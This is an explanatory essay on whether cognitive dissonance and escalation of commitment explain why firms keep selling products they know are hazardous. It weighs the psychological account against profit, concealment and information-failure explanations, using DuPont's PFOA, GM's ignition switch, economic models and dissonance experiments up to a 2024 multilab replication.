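# Cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment in firms invested in hazardous products

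## What the explanation claims, and what it competes with

Cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment are ideas from social and organisational psychology about how past choices affect present ones. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that this discomfort drives people to change what they think or do. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Together they offer an explanation for a recurring pattern in business history, in which a company learns that its product is dangerous but keeps selling it, and its managers say they believe it is safe.

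Suppose a small company makes a spray sealant for wooden floors. The company borrowed to build its plant, the sealant sells well, and the managers who launched it owe their careers to it. Then the company's own laboratory finds that the vapour scars the lungs of some users. The managers read the findings, question the method, order another study and keep selling the sealant. When a reporter calls, they say it is safe if people follow the instructions, and they seem to believe this.

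The psychological explanation is roughly that people find it uncomfortable to think both "I am a decent person" and "my product injures people." They can ease that discomfort, which is called dissonance reduction, by changing a belief, adding a justification, playing the matter down or changing what they do. The managers could ease it by withdrawing the sealant, which would be very expensive, or by deciding that the laboratory made a mistake, which would cost nothing. They also want to show themselves and others that the original decision was right, a motive called self-justification, and the money in the plant strengthens it. That money is a sunk cost, meaning that no present choice can recover it, so it should not affect the decision, but people let it do so. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, named this the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue an endeavour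 once one has put money, effort or time into it.

### Spending more and seeing less

This explanation contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that past investment makes managers keep spending. The second is that past investment lowers their risk perception, meaning their own estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is. Either could be true without the other. A manager might privately accept the laboratory's findings but keep spending because stopping would mean admitting an error to the board. A retired manager who no longer has any spending decisions to make might still maintain that the sealant never hurt anyone.

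Arkes and Blumer found that people with a sunk cost in a project gave higher estimates of its chance of success, which suggests that the two claims are linked and that optimism leads to the extra spending. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel tested whether the spending depends on the belief. Their participants read about a project with or without a sunk cost, and half of each group also read a precise figure for its chance of success, which left little room for wishful estimates. The participants who had the figure still showed the sunk-cost effect. So people can persist without first becoming more optimistic, and the sealant managers' persistence alone is weak evidence about what they believe.

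Another gap is that these studies concern the belief that a project will succeed, and a manager can be far too hopeful about sales while judging the injuries accurately. Kelly and Milkman's account of confirmation bias in *Escalation of Commitment* has the same limit. They write that after committing to a choice, people notice and overweight the evidence that supports it, and so may be less aware of problems with the investment or underestimate how severe those problems are. The problems they have in mind are signs that the investment is doing badly. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people also overlook or underestimate injuries such as scarred lungs.

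The claim about risk perception also depends on whether managers sincerely believe what they say, meaning that they hold the belief in private and act on it. A manager who calls the sealant safe in public but keeps it out of her own house does not sincerely believe it is safe. Press statements alone can therefore hardly support the claim.

### Losing investments and profitable hazards

The main difficulty of the subject is the kind of case that escalation researchers study. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for situations in which a person invests further despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. They exclude the many cases in which putting more money into a struggling venture is the best option. In their examples from the field, bankers hold on to bad loans and basketball teams keep playing expensive recruits who perform poorly, and in both cases the party that persists also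 bears the loss.

The sealant makes money for the firm and mainly harms the people who breathe it. Harm to customers, workers or the public does not appear in the firm's accounts unless someone forces the firm to pay for it. Most of the hazardous products that companies have fought to keep on the market were profitable in this way. The standard definition of escalation, read strictly, therefore excludes these cases, because continuing was not unwise for the investor.

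Continuing to put money into a losing venture therefore suggests an error, since a person who cared only about the money would stop, whereas continuing with a profitable hazard does not. The feedback also differs, because a bad loan shows up in the bank's own books within months, while a lung disease may take decades to appear, in people the company has never met. A profitable hazard can still become a losing investment if lawsuits mount until the sealant costs more than it brings in, and from then on the escalation research applies to it directly.

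### A worked example

Some figures for the sealant company show how much persistence can be explained without psychology. The company has spent $10 million developing the product and owes its lender $30 million whether or not it continues. It will earn $35 million from now on if it continues and nothing if it stops. Continuing will do expected harm of $50 million to outsiders. The company has no other assets, and for now nobody can make it pay for the harm.

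| | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −10 | −10 |
| Owed in either case | −30 | −30 |
| Earnings from now on | +35 | 0 |
| Total for the firm | −5 | −40 |
| Harm to outsiders | −50 | 0 |

The 10 appears in both columns, so it cannot favour either choice. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, identify four quantities that may be crucial to a decision to recommit: the expected benefits and costs of completing a project, and the benefits and costs that arise only from stopping it. All four lie in the future. A manager who says "we can't stop now, we've put 10 into this" has made a mistake in reasoning, even though continuing is the more profitable option here.

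The 30 also appears in both columns, so continuing beats stopping by 35 with or without the debt. But while the 10 has already been spent, the firm still has to find the 30. If it continues, it can repay its lender and keep 5, whereas if it stops, it cannot repay and is insolvent. A spending commitment, which is a contract to pay in future, has the same effect if the firm cannot cancel it, and AI companies have signed such contracts for computing capacity on a very large scale.

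Under limited liability, owners can lose only what they have put in. If the firm stops, it is insolvent, leaving the owner with 0 and the lender short by 30. If it continues, the owner has 5 and the lender is repaid in full. Both therefore prefer to continue, though the lender has much more at stake. The managers, who would lose their jobs if the firm stopped, presumably agree. For society, repaying the debt is only a transfer, so continuing produces 35 of earnings and 50 of harm, a net loss of 15. The loss is smaller if customers value the sealant at more than they pay for it, since this calculation counts only earnings as a benefit. Even an unbiased owner, who ignores the 10 and knows the harm exactly, would continue despite the loss to society.

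Courts are supposed to close this gap. Suppose the victims have a probability *q* of winning and would be awarded the full 50. A company with ample other assets would expect 35 − 50*q* from continuing, and would stop once *q* passed 70%. But the victims can take only 5 from the owner of the sealant company, so she expects 5(1 − *q*) from continuing, which is more than the 0 she gets from stopping unless *q* is one. Shavell (1986) worked out the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would one of $30,000. Where the law makes it pay for any harm it causes, it may therefore take on too much risky activity and spend too little on care, even though it misjudges nothing.

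Firms do seem to respond to incentives of this kind. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied the effects of a Supreme Court decision that gave some American parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, and the evidence pointed to lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production. The effect was modest, but it came from a change in who pays for cleanup, and there is no reason to think that anyone's feelings about past investments had changed.

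Belief can still matter. The owner's personal stake in continuing is only 5, and most people give strangers some weight. If she counts each dollar of harm to others as 20 cents of her own money, harm of 50 weighs 10 with her, and she stops. If she has come to believe that the harm is only 20, it weighs 4, and she continues. Her distorted perception of the risk then decides the outcome. Dissonance could matter for a profitable hazard in this way, by leading people who care somewhat about others to continue when a ruthless owner would continue even without the distorted belief.

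### Three rival explanations

An explanation from dissonance and escalation competes with at least three others. One, which follows from the worked example, is that continuing was profitable, so no bias was needed. Shapira and Zingales (2026) make this case in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* with figures for the chemical company DuPont, which used PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical, to make Teflon. In 1984 DuPont learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water near its West Virginia plant. Its executives could stop using the chemical, burn off the emissions, or carry on as before, and they chose to carry on and more than doubled production.

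Shapira and Zingales estimate, in 1984 dollars, that PFOA brought in about $1.1 billion in profits and did at least $369 million of harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours, and that burning off the emissions would have cost about $19 million. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and related costs, but so much later that the sum was worth only about $100 million in 1984. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million loss makes financial sense for the company only if the chance of having to pay is above 19%. On these figures, Teflon may have been worth more to society than the harm it did, though the estimate of harm is low, but refusing to spend the $19 million was clearly wasteful.

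It is not known how likely DuPont's executives thought it was that the company would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives' estimate must have been under 19%, because exposing DuPont took four unlikely events in a row, among them a corporate defence lawyer taking the neighbours' side and a legal doctrine that the state's highest court had only just adopted. The argument is weaker than it looks, because multiplying the odds of each step gives only the chance of that particular route to discovery, and there may have been others. Their calculation also leaves out damage to the company's reputation. It makes a good case that DuPont could have made the same choice with a clear view of the risks, but it does not show that the executives had one.

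The second rival explanation is that managers knew about the harm and concealed it. If so, their statements were lies, and there is no sincere belief to explain. DuPont again supplies evidence. Shapira and Zingales describe an in-house lawyer's workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, and a 1994 memo with numbered copies that recipients had to return for shredding. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Yet Shapira and Zingales do not conclude that senior people consciously chose to harm anyone. They find that the size of the effects was truly uncertain and that the company decided not to reduce that uncertainty. A refusal to investigate does little to distinguish between the explanations, since a liar, a calculating profit-maximiser and a person protecting a comfortable belief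 would all have reason to refuse.

The third possibility is that the warning never reached the people who made the decisions. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. He told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014) that engineers knew the switch could cut the engine, but that those investigating the car in 2004 and 2005 did not class this as a safety problem because they did not understand that the slip also disabled the airbags. They therefore debated whether a repair was worth its cost. The engineer who had approved the faulty switch later changed the part without changing its number, which misled investigators for years.

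According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Valukas found that top executives, including the chief executive Mary Barra, did not know of the defect until December 2013, though the mother of a woman who died in one of the cars questioned that. A company can also be partly responsible for its executives' ignorance. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes staff who were reluctant to report problems to their superiors and uneasy about putting safety concerns in writing. Similarly, at DuPont, the memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure" but, as Shapira and Zingales point out, omitted key details about the chemical. An executive who had only that memo could have sincerely believed the product was safe, and so would have had no dissonance to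 reduce.

These explanations can all be true of one company, and even of one meeting, but they predict different behavior. If managers concealed what they knew, they should have expressed more concern about the hazard in private than in public. If they continued because it was profitable, managers who had no part in the original decision should continue too, and should stop when the law makes stopping cheaper. If the warning never reached the people deciding, they should change course once it does. Only the psychological explanation implies that, among people with the same facts and the same money at stake, those who made the original decision will persist longer or see less danger than those who inherited it. That comparison is hard to make inside a real company because the people who launched a product usually differ from their successors in what they know and what they stand to lose, and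 they may have thought it safe from the start. In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign who makes the original decision, as the psychologist Barry Staw did in 1976.

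## Theories of how investment could change a belief about danger

Staw took the idea for his experiment from dissonance theory, which Festinger had set out in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). The theory concerns cognitions, meaning anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own conduct. Two related cognitions are dissonant if accepting one would lead a person to expect the opposite of the other. Festinger's example was a smoker who learns that smoking is bad for the health. This knowledge is dissonant with the smoker's knowledge that they smoke.

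Whether two thoughts are dissonant depends on what a person wants as well as on logic. Festinger also described a card player who keeps losing, knows that the others at the table may be professionals, and plays on. The economist Yuzhao Yang, in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, quotes Festinger's comment that these thoughts are dissonant only if the player wants to win. Likewise, "I sell this sealant" and "it scars people's lungs" are dissonant only for a manager who cares about the harm. A manager who is indifferent to customers has no discomfort to reduce, so the theory applies only to people with at least some conscience.

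The discomfort grows with the importance of the clashing thoughts and with their share of all the person's relevant thoughts. Psychologists often write this as a ratio. Suppose the injuries weigh 6 in the sealant manager's mind and her reasons for selling weigh 4. The dissonant share is then 6/10, or 0.60. If she finds further reasons that weigh 5, the share falls to 6/15, or 0.40. If she instead persuades herself that the injuries matter half as much, it falls to 3/7, or 0.43. Nobody can measure these weights, but in this example she gets about the same relief from adding reasons to sell as from discounting the injuries.

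When thoughts conflict, Festinger expected people to change whichever is easiest to change. A thought about one's own conduct is hard to change if changing the conduct would be painful or expensive, and a thought about a physical fact is hard to change if the fact is obvious. Investment can therefore affect a belief about danger by making the conduct harder to change. If so, outright denial should be most common while the evidence of danger is weak, and managers should turn to other excuses as it gets stronger.

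The theory is much vaguer about which excuse a given person will choose. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) turns versions of dissonance theory into instructions for language models that play the subjects of classic experiments. In Festinger's version, the simulated person produces three possible ways to reduce the dissonance, by adjusting a belief, an attitude or a plan, then picks one based on how easy it is and on the character's personality and past habits. These criteria are sensible, but there are so many that a critic could fit the theory to almost any choice after the event.

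### Conditions that later researchers added

Festinger's definition of dissonance covered nearly any inconsistency, and his successors narrowed it by adding conditions such as free choice. People who act under orders have a ready explanation for what they did, so they should feel less need to change their minds about it. This condition is now in some doubt, because a 2024 replication across many laboratories by David Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in attitude between participants with high and low freedom of choice.

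Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in *A New Look at Dissonance Theory* (1984) that people feel dissonance when they have brought about something unwanted, could have foreseen it and hold themselves responsible, rather than because of inconsistency itself. On this account, if a company launches a sealant and nobody could have foreseen that it would damage lungs, the launch causes little dissonance. Sales made after a laboratory reports the damage would cause more, because managers can then foresee the harm. The pressure to deny the danger would therefore begin with the report and grow with each month of further sales, so the relevant commitment is partly one that managers make after the warning.

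Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, argued that dissonance arises when people's conduct conflicts with their image of themselves as competent and moral. A failed investment threatens a manager's sense of competence, while a profitable product that injures people threatens her sense of being moral. The conflict should be strongest in people who think well of themselves. Claude Steele added in his theory of self-affirmation (1988) that people can repair their self-image in an unrelated way, such as by giving to charity, and then no longer need to resolve the original conflict.

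### Ways out of the discomfort

The sealant manager has at least seven ways to feel better, and most of them leave her estimate of the danger alone.

| Route | What she might say | Her estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the hazard | "The lab used ten times the vapour anyone breathes at home." | Falls |
| Add a justification | "Four hundred families live off this plant." | Unchanged |
| Play the matter down | "Half of what's under your sink is bad for you." | Unchanged, but it bothers her less |
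| Shift responsibility | "The tin tells them to open a window." | Unchanged |
| Repair her self-image | "We paid for the new wing of the hospital." | Unchanged |
| Avoid information | "Don't send me the interim figures." | Stays where it was |
| Change what she does | "Stop the line until we've replaced the solvent." | Unchanged until the product is safer |

Dissonance theory therefore predicts only that she will find some relief, not that she will come to think the sealant is safe. A manager who talks about the four hundred families may accurately estimate how many customers will fall ill. Her remark, if sincere, is evidence of dissonance reduction but not of a distorted perception of risk.

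Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, sort the means of self-deception into three groups: avoiding information, failing to take in bad news, and self-signaling, which means acting in a way that one can later treat as evidence. Their example of self-signaling is someone with symptoms of illness who takes on strenuous or even dangerous activities as "proof" that everything is fine. A manager might spray her firm's product on the floors of her own house for the same reason. This would be better evidence than a press statement that she believes the product is safe, but she might be doing it to quiet a doubt.

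### From changing one's mind to spending more

In the classic dissonance experiments, participants had already done the thing that troubled them and could change only their opinion of it. Staw pointed out in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) that managers usually have another option, which is to commit more money and try to make the original decision come out right. A manager who is personally responsible for a failing project therefore has a motive to invest more because it is failing, a motive that someone who inherited the project lacks.

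In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981), Staw described self-justification as one of several reasons people persist with a decision. They may also want to justify it to others, or think that others admire consistency in a leader. They also consider how likely further investment is to succeed and how much success would be worth. Self-justification can also distort these estimates, making the prospects look better than they are.

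The theory needs adjusting to fit the sealant. More money can rescue a product that sells badly, but it cannot undo an injury. A finding that the vapour is harmless would vindicate the launch, so self-justifying managers should be keen to pay for further studies and for experts who doubt the first one. A company that expected lawsuits would pay for the same things, so the spending alone does not show self-justification. Good sales also reassure the managers that they chose well commercially, which removes much of the threat to their competence that Staw had in mind. Any pressure to justify a profitable hazard therefore has to come mainly from moral concerns.

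### Persistence without a changed belief

Several other theories explain why people stay with a failing project, and most don't require anyone's view of the facts to change. Glen Whyte (1986) proposed that prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, could replace self-justification as the explanation. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which makes them willing to gamble when they are behind.

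Suppose the pain of a loss and the pleasure of a gain each equal the square root of the amount in millions of dollars. A manager has lost $36 million on a project. If she stops, her pain is 6. If she invests another $28 million, she has a 40% chance of recovering everything and a 60% chance of losing $64 million in total, for a pain of 8. Continuing raises her expected loss to $38.4 million but lowers her expected pain to 4.8, so she continues. If she had written off the $36 million and counted from today, she would have seen a 40% chance of gaining $36 million and a 60% chance of losing $28 million. Her expected pleasure of 2.4 would have been less than her expected pain of 3.2, so she would have stopped.

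She knows the odds throughout, and it doesn't matter who lost the first $36 million, as long as she still counts it as a loss to be recovered. Prospect theory's prediction is less clear when the hazardous product is profitable. If managers take the current profits as their reference point, withdrawing the product is a certain loss and continuing is a gamble on not being sued, which favours continuing. But the theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, and a manager who gave too much weight to a small chance of ruinous lawsuits would be too cautious.

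Reputation gives a manager a more calculating reason to continue a failing project. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a manager who knows that his project is failing when the people who judge him do not. Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that projects fail 20% of the time under able managers and 60% of the time under less able ones. If a manager reveals a failure by stopping a project, a board that reasons correctly lowers its estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to 25%. If he continues, he can keep his standing, at least for a while, at the owners' expense. His public optimism would then be insincere, and he would willingly stop if he could blame the decision on a recession.

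McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2007), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argued that taking past spending into account can even be rational, because it may carry information about future success. For example, a farmer might know that water lies at one of five depths under her field, all equally likely. The first stretch she digs has a one in five chance of reaching water. After three dry stretches, the next has a one in two chance, so she has more reason to dig than when she started. If water usually lay near the surface, three dry stretches would be a reason to give up. They also pointed out that someone who has spent most of a budget may be unable to afford a fresh start elsewhere, and that a reputation for finishing things can be worth having.

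A similar argument gives an innocent explanation for how a long-standing investment could lower someone's perception of risk. Suppose a manager initially thinks the sealant is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and knows that a harmful sealant would have a 90% chance of producing complaints within a year. After a year without complaints, she should put the chance that it is harmful at about 9%. But if the disease takes twenty years to appear, a year without complaints is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. A manager who says "we've sold this for ten years and nobody has been hurt" may therefore be reasoning soundly about burns but not about lung disease. Someone with no financial stake in the company could make the same mistake.

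### Choosing a belief

The theories above describe influences on belief fairly loosely, but economists have built models in which a person in effect chooses a belief, weighing the comfort it brings against the consequences of being wrong. George Akerlof and William Dickens began this work in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they adopt it.

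Their main example is a worker in a hazardous industry. In the first period, no safety equipment exists, and the worker's only choice is how dangerous to believe the job is. The more dangerous he believes it is, the more fear he lives with. In the second period, he can buy new equipment that removes both the danger and the fear, and he decides whether to do so based on the belief he has already formed.

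Let *H* be the true expected harm in the second period, *S* the price of the equipment and *F* the cost of one period of full fear. Let *b* be the fraction of the true risk that the worker believes he faces, from 0 for complete denial to 1 for full honesty. If he goes without the equipment in the second period, he expects harm of *bH* and fear of *bF*, so he buys it when *b*(*H* + *F*) is at least *S*. The harm in the first period is the same whatever he believes, so it can be left out of the comparison.

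Take *H* = 20, *S* = 18 and *F* = 8.

| Belief | Fear in the first period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete denial (*b* = 0) | 0 | 20 of harm | 20 |
| The lowest belief that leads him to buy (*b* = 18/28, about 0.64) | 5.1 | 18 for equipment | 23.1 |
| Full honesty (*b* = 1) | 8 | 18 for equipment | 26 |

Denial gives the worker the lowest total loss, so he goes without equipment that costs 18 and would save him 20. With these figures, he would buy it if the price were below about 15.6, or if full fear were equivalent to a loss of less than 2.5. A worker who frightens easily is therefore more likely to go unprotected, because he finds an honest belief more unpleasant. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring the equipment could make workers better off. The worker in this example would pay 18 and could still spend the first period believing he was safe.

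He is, however, deceiving himself about a danger to himself, and his injuries limit how much self-deception is worthwhile. A manager whose product injures strangers does not suffer those injuries. Suppose that the sealant will do 20 of harm to customers, which counts as 4 to the manager at the earlier rate of 20 cents on the dollar, and that a fully honest belief would add 8 in guilt each period. A better valve would prevent the harm for 3, so by her own values it is worth buying. But the lowest belief that would lead her to buy it is a quarter of the truth, which brings guilt of 2 and, with the price of the valve, a total loss of 5. Denial leaves her with a loss of only 4, so she denies the danger and does not buy a valve that would have prevented 20 of harm to others. If guilt works like fear, denial should come more easily when the harm falls on outsiders, as long as the person cares enough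 to feel guilty at all.

As *Type Indeterminacy* notes, the model's workers are fully aware of how their view of the world is biased and keep to it anyway. It is hard to see how anyone could believe something while knowing they had picked it for comfort.

### How denial spreads through a firm

In *Groupthink* (2013), Roland Bénabou models people as having imperfect memories. A person can accept bad news or explain it away, but if he explains it away, he cannot later recall what it originally was. If he knows he tends to do this, he discounts his optimism, but not entirely. Because people enjoy or dread the future before it arrives, explaining away bad news lets him stay hopeful, but he may also keep working at something he should have dropped.

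Bénabou mainly studies what happens when several such people share a project. Suppose bad news arrives about a venture that most people had thought was 90% likely to be sound. If everyone keeps working on it, each member will eventually lose 10, of which 2 comes from his own work and 8 from his colleagues' work. The effort of working subtracts a further 1. Had the venture been sound, each member would have gained 10. Everyone feels hope or dread worth a quarter of the gain or loss he expects.

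If a member's colleagues accept the bad news and stop, he can expect a payoff of 0 by doing the same. Denying the news would give him hope worth 2.5, but he would waste 1 in effort and lose another 2, so he is better off accepting it. If his colleagues carry on regardless, he expects a loss of 8 if he accepts the news, and dread of that loss takes away another 2. Denial would replace the dread with hope worth about 2. This improvement of 4 is more than the 3 he again loses by denying the news, so he joins them. The group can settle into either state, but each member ends up with 0 if all are realistic and −9 if all are in denial.

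In Bénabou's model, denial spreads when colleagues' persistence makes the truth worse for an employee who faces it. If their persistence benefits him, he can be realistic more easily, and denial limits itself. While the sealant is profitable and the injured cannot sue, each employee gains from the others' willingness to keep making it, so the model gives no reason to expect denial to spread. It would spread if lawsuits threatened everyone's job and pension, if the workers breathed the vapour themselves, or if they felt bad enough about the customers. The model allows for concern about others but does not establish how much of it employees feel.

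Managers mostly influence workers' beliefs, rather than the other way around. An over-optimistic manager can cause workers to lose their jobs, while workers who try too hard do a manager little harm. Workers therefore have more reason to avoid facing the consequences of a manager's denial than a manager has to avoid facing the consequences of theirs, and Bénabou shows that under certain conditions they copy whichever attitude the manager takes. They come to hold the belief themselves, rather than merely obeying. Nor are they learning from the manager, because in the model everyone sees the same news and nobody has private information. In a real firm, subordinates may instead adopt the manager's belief because they assume the manager knows something they do not.

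In Bénabou's account of asset markets, the more of an asset someone already holds, the larger the loss he would have to acknowledge, so the more likely he is to ignore a warning and buy more. The same applies to skills that are useful in only one industry. This resembles the sunk-cost effect but depends on the part of the investment that can still lose value. Money that is lost whatever happens would have no effect, and someone who inherited the asset would be as tempted to deny the warning as someone who bought it.

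Groups in this state also treat dissenters badly. Once people have invested, a colleague who insists on the bad news can no longer improve their decisions and only spoils their hopes, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou argues that organisations therefore do well to protect whistle-blowers before any unwelcome news arises.

### Dissonance after a sensible choice

Yang's 2025 model again concerns an individual, who acts, adjusts a belief, and then acts again, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model. Adjusting the belief is mentally harder the further it moves from the original. A number called the dissonance factor represents how strongly the person wants to think well of what they have done.

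Yang's opening example is also set in a chemical plant. A worker thinks the chemical there is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. A period's work is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so the job has an expected value of −1. In a recession his alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative is worth 0, which is better than the job. But he will stay if he has meanwhile persuaded himself that the chance of poison is below one third. The size of the shift in his belief depends on how much the chemical's safety matters to him. Two periods at a safe plant are worth 12 more to him than two periods at a poisonous one. With a dissonance factor of 0.1 and no discounting of the future, the model multiplies the odds of poison by *e*<sup>−1.2</sup>. His belief falls from 50% to 23%, and he stays. A worker who sat out the recession and then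 received the same offer would still put the chance at 50% and turn it down.

In Yang's model, taking the job was at least as good as the alternative whether or not the chemical was poisonous, and the worker has learned nothing new about the chemical since. He distorts his belief merely because he has acted and might come to harm, whereas Staw's managers are defending a decision that went badly. In a firm, Yang's model would apply before any warning arrived, and to managers whose original decision was reasonable.

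Yang extends the model to include self-image. An investor holds an asset that has a two in three chance of being the right one. In one version she chose it herself, so being right would also show that she has ability, which brings her a payoff of 1 later. In the other, a fund manager chose it for her. If the possible loss on the asset is close to zero, and the dissonance factor and the weight on the future are both 1, her belief that it is the right asset rises to 84% when she chose it and stays at 67% when the manager did. The model reproduces the free-choice condition, the part of dissonance theory that the 2024 replication failed to support. Yang acknowledges that result but judges that earlier research, on balance, favours the condition.

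The model also predicts how pay affects self-deception. Money that a person receives whether or not the product is safe gives her a good reason for having gone along, so she has less to justify. A stake that pays off only if the product is safe leaves her with more to justify. An executive on a large fixed salary should therefore deceive herself less than one who holds shares, even if the two earn the same on average. Good information reduces the uncertainty that dissonance depends on, but Yang finds that poor information can cause dissonance and leave a person worse off than no information would. If so, a weak early study of a hazard might do more to harden opinion inside a company than to change it.

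Other models explain beliefs without referring to past choices. In *Priors and Desires*, people think an event is more likely the more they stand to gain from it. An optimist becomes more confident of good weather after deciding on a picnic, but not after deciding to stay at home. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) also ties beliefs to the action a person has chosen, and suggests that the beliefs might change if the person had to act differently. On this view, the sealant manager thinks the vapour is harmless because she is selling the sealant now, and her past decision to launch it has no effect on her belief.

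### When the original decision maker leaves

The theories differ most usefully in their predictions for a case where a manager retires, sells her shares, and is replaced by someone with the same information and financial interest that she had. They differ both on what happens when the successor takes over and on what the former manager thinks after she leaves.

| Explanation | The successor | The predecessor in office | The predecessor in retirement |
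|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Readier to stop | Underestimates the danger, if denial is her way out | Still underestimates it |
| Prospect theory | Readier to stop if she counts from the day she arrived | Judges the danger accurately | Judges it accurately |
| Reputation or job | Readier to stop, since the blame falls on someone else | Judges it accurately but does not say so | Can afford to say so |
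| Information from past experience | Continues until new evidence arrives | Believes what the evidence supports | Believes the same |
| Denial driven by a present stake | Continues, and comes to underestimate the danger too | Underestimates it | Gradually sees it more clearly |

In Yang's model, both self-image and a present stake distort belief, so it falls between the first and last rows. Under this model, a successor should be less biased than the person who made the original choice, but still biased.

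New chief executives often sell off what their predecessors bought, but this alone does little to show which explanation in the table is right. Three of them predict it, and in two of those the predecessor may have known the true situation. Telling them apart would also require knowing what she thought in private. Her opinions in retirement would help, although a former executive who might still be sued has reason to repeat what she said in office.

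Bénabou and Tirole offer further signs that a belief serves a purpose rather than being a simple error. Education and analytical skill make ordinary reasoning mistakes rarer, but clever people are often better at explaining away evidence they dislike. People also get angry when a cherished belief is challenged, whereas someone who was merely mistaken should be glad of the correction. A chief scientist who is careful about everything except the sealant, and who loses his temper when a junior colleague brings it up, fits this pattern well, but he might also behave this way because he privately knows about the danger and fears being found out.

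A board that wants to keep the sealant on the market will probably appoint a successor who already thinks it is safe. She may then sell it for as long as her predecessor did, even though she has no past decision to defend and no discomfort to relieve.

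## Experiments on whether commitment changes what people believe

To test whether commitment changes beliefs or people just commit to what they already believe in, experimenters can randomly assign who commits and then compare the groups' beliefs.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Male students at Stanford spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant was away, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. A control group did the same tasks but told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5. The interviewer appeared to be running a separate survey for the department and did not know which group each student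 was in.

The control group averaged −0.45, the students paid $20 averaged −0.05, and the students paid $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted this pattern because they thought $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 was not, so the students paid $1 would have more discomfort to relieve. They also recorded the conversations, and raters judged the $20 group to be slightly more persuasive, if anything, so the $1 group's higher average was not simply the result of arguing harder.

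The separate interview makes it more likely that the students sincerely believed what they said. But there were only 20 students in each group, and Festinger and Carlsmith had left out 11 of the original 71. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who told the next participant the truth and one who asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. Students like these were probably the least likely to believe their own lie, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the result. The belief was also easy to change, since nobody can prove that a student did not enjoy himself.

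Robert Knox and James Inkster (1968) asked some bettors at a racetrack about their horse's chances just before they bet their own money, and others just after. According to a summary by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, which DePalma (2007) quotes in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets*, those who had just bet were much more confident, although nothing about the horse had changed. *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) found the same difference between visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play a game of chance and those who had just committed themselves to one.

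People in these studies chose whether to bet rather than being randomly assigned. Doubtful people in the queue can leave before betting, so those who have already bet may be a little more confident on average even if nobody has changed their mind. The same selection problem arises with managers who stay at a firm because they already think its product is safe.

If investment changes belief, a larger investment should change it more. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991) tested this in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance* with 129 bettors at a track in West Virginia. Confidence was again higher after the bet than before it, but people who bet more than $5 were not significantly more confident than those who bet less. The bets were small and the bettors chose the amounts, so this is only weak evidence that the size of an investment doesn't matter.

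### The replication of 2024

From the late 1960s, researchers often gave students a choice instead of a bribe. They had students write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they were free to refuse and telling others to do it. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran such an experiment in 1983, with ten students in each group, and the effect was 2.4 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

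Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on that experiment. They fixed their design and main analyses in advance, then recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. After exclusions, 3,822 students remained, enough to detect even a small effect.

In most of the laboratories, students heard that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise, supposedly for the committee making the decision. A second group also wrote arguments for it, but the experimenter reminded them that this was voluntary and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most of the students had rated their support for higher fees at least a week earlier, and all of them rated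 it after writing.

| | Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | Argued for higher fees, under instruction | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for higher fees before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
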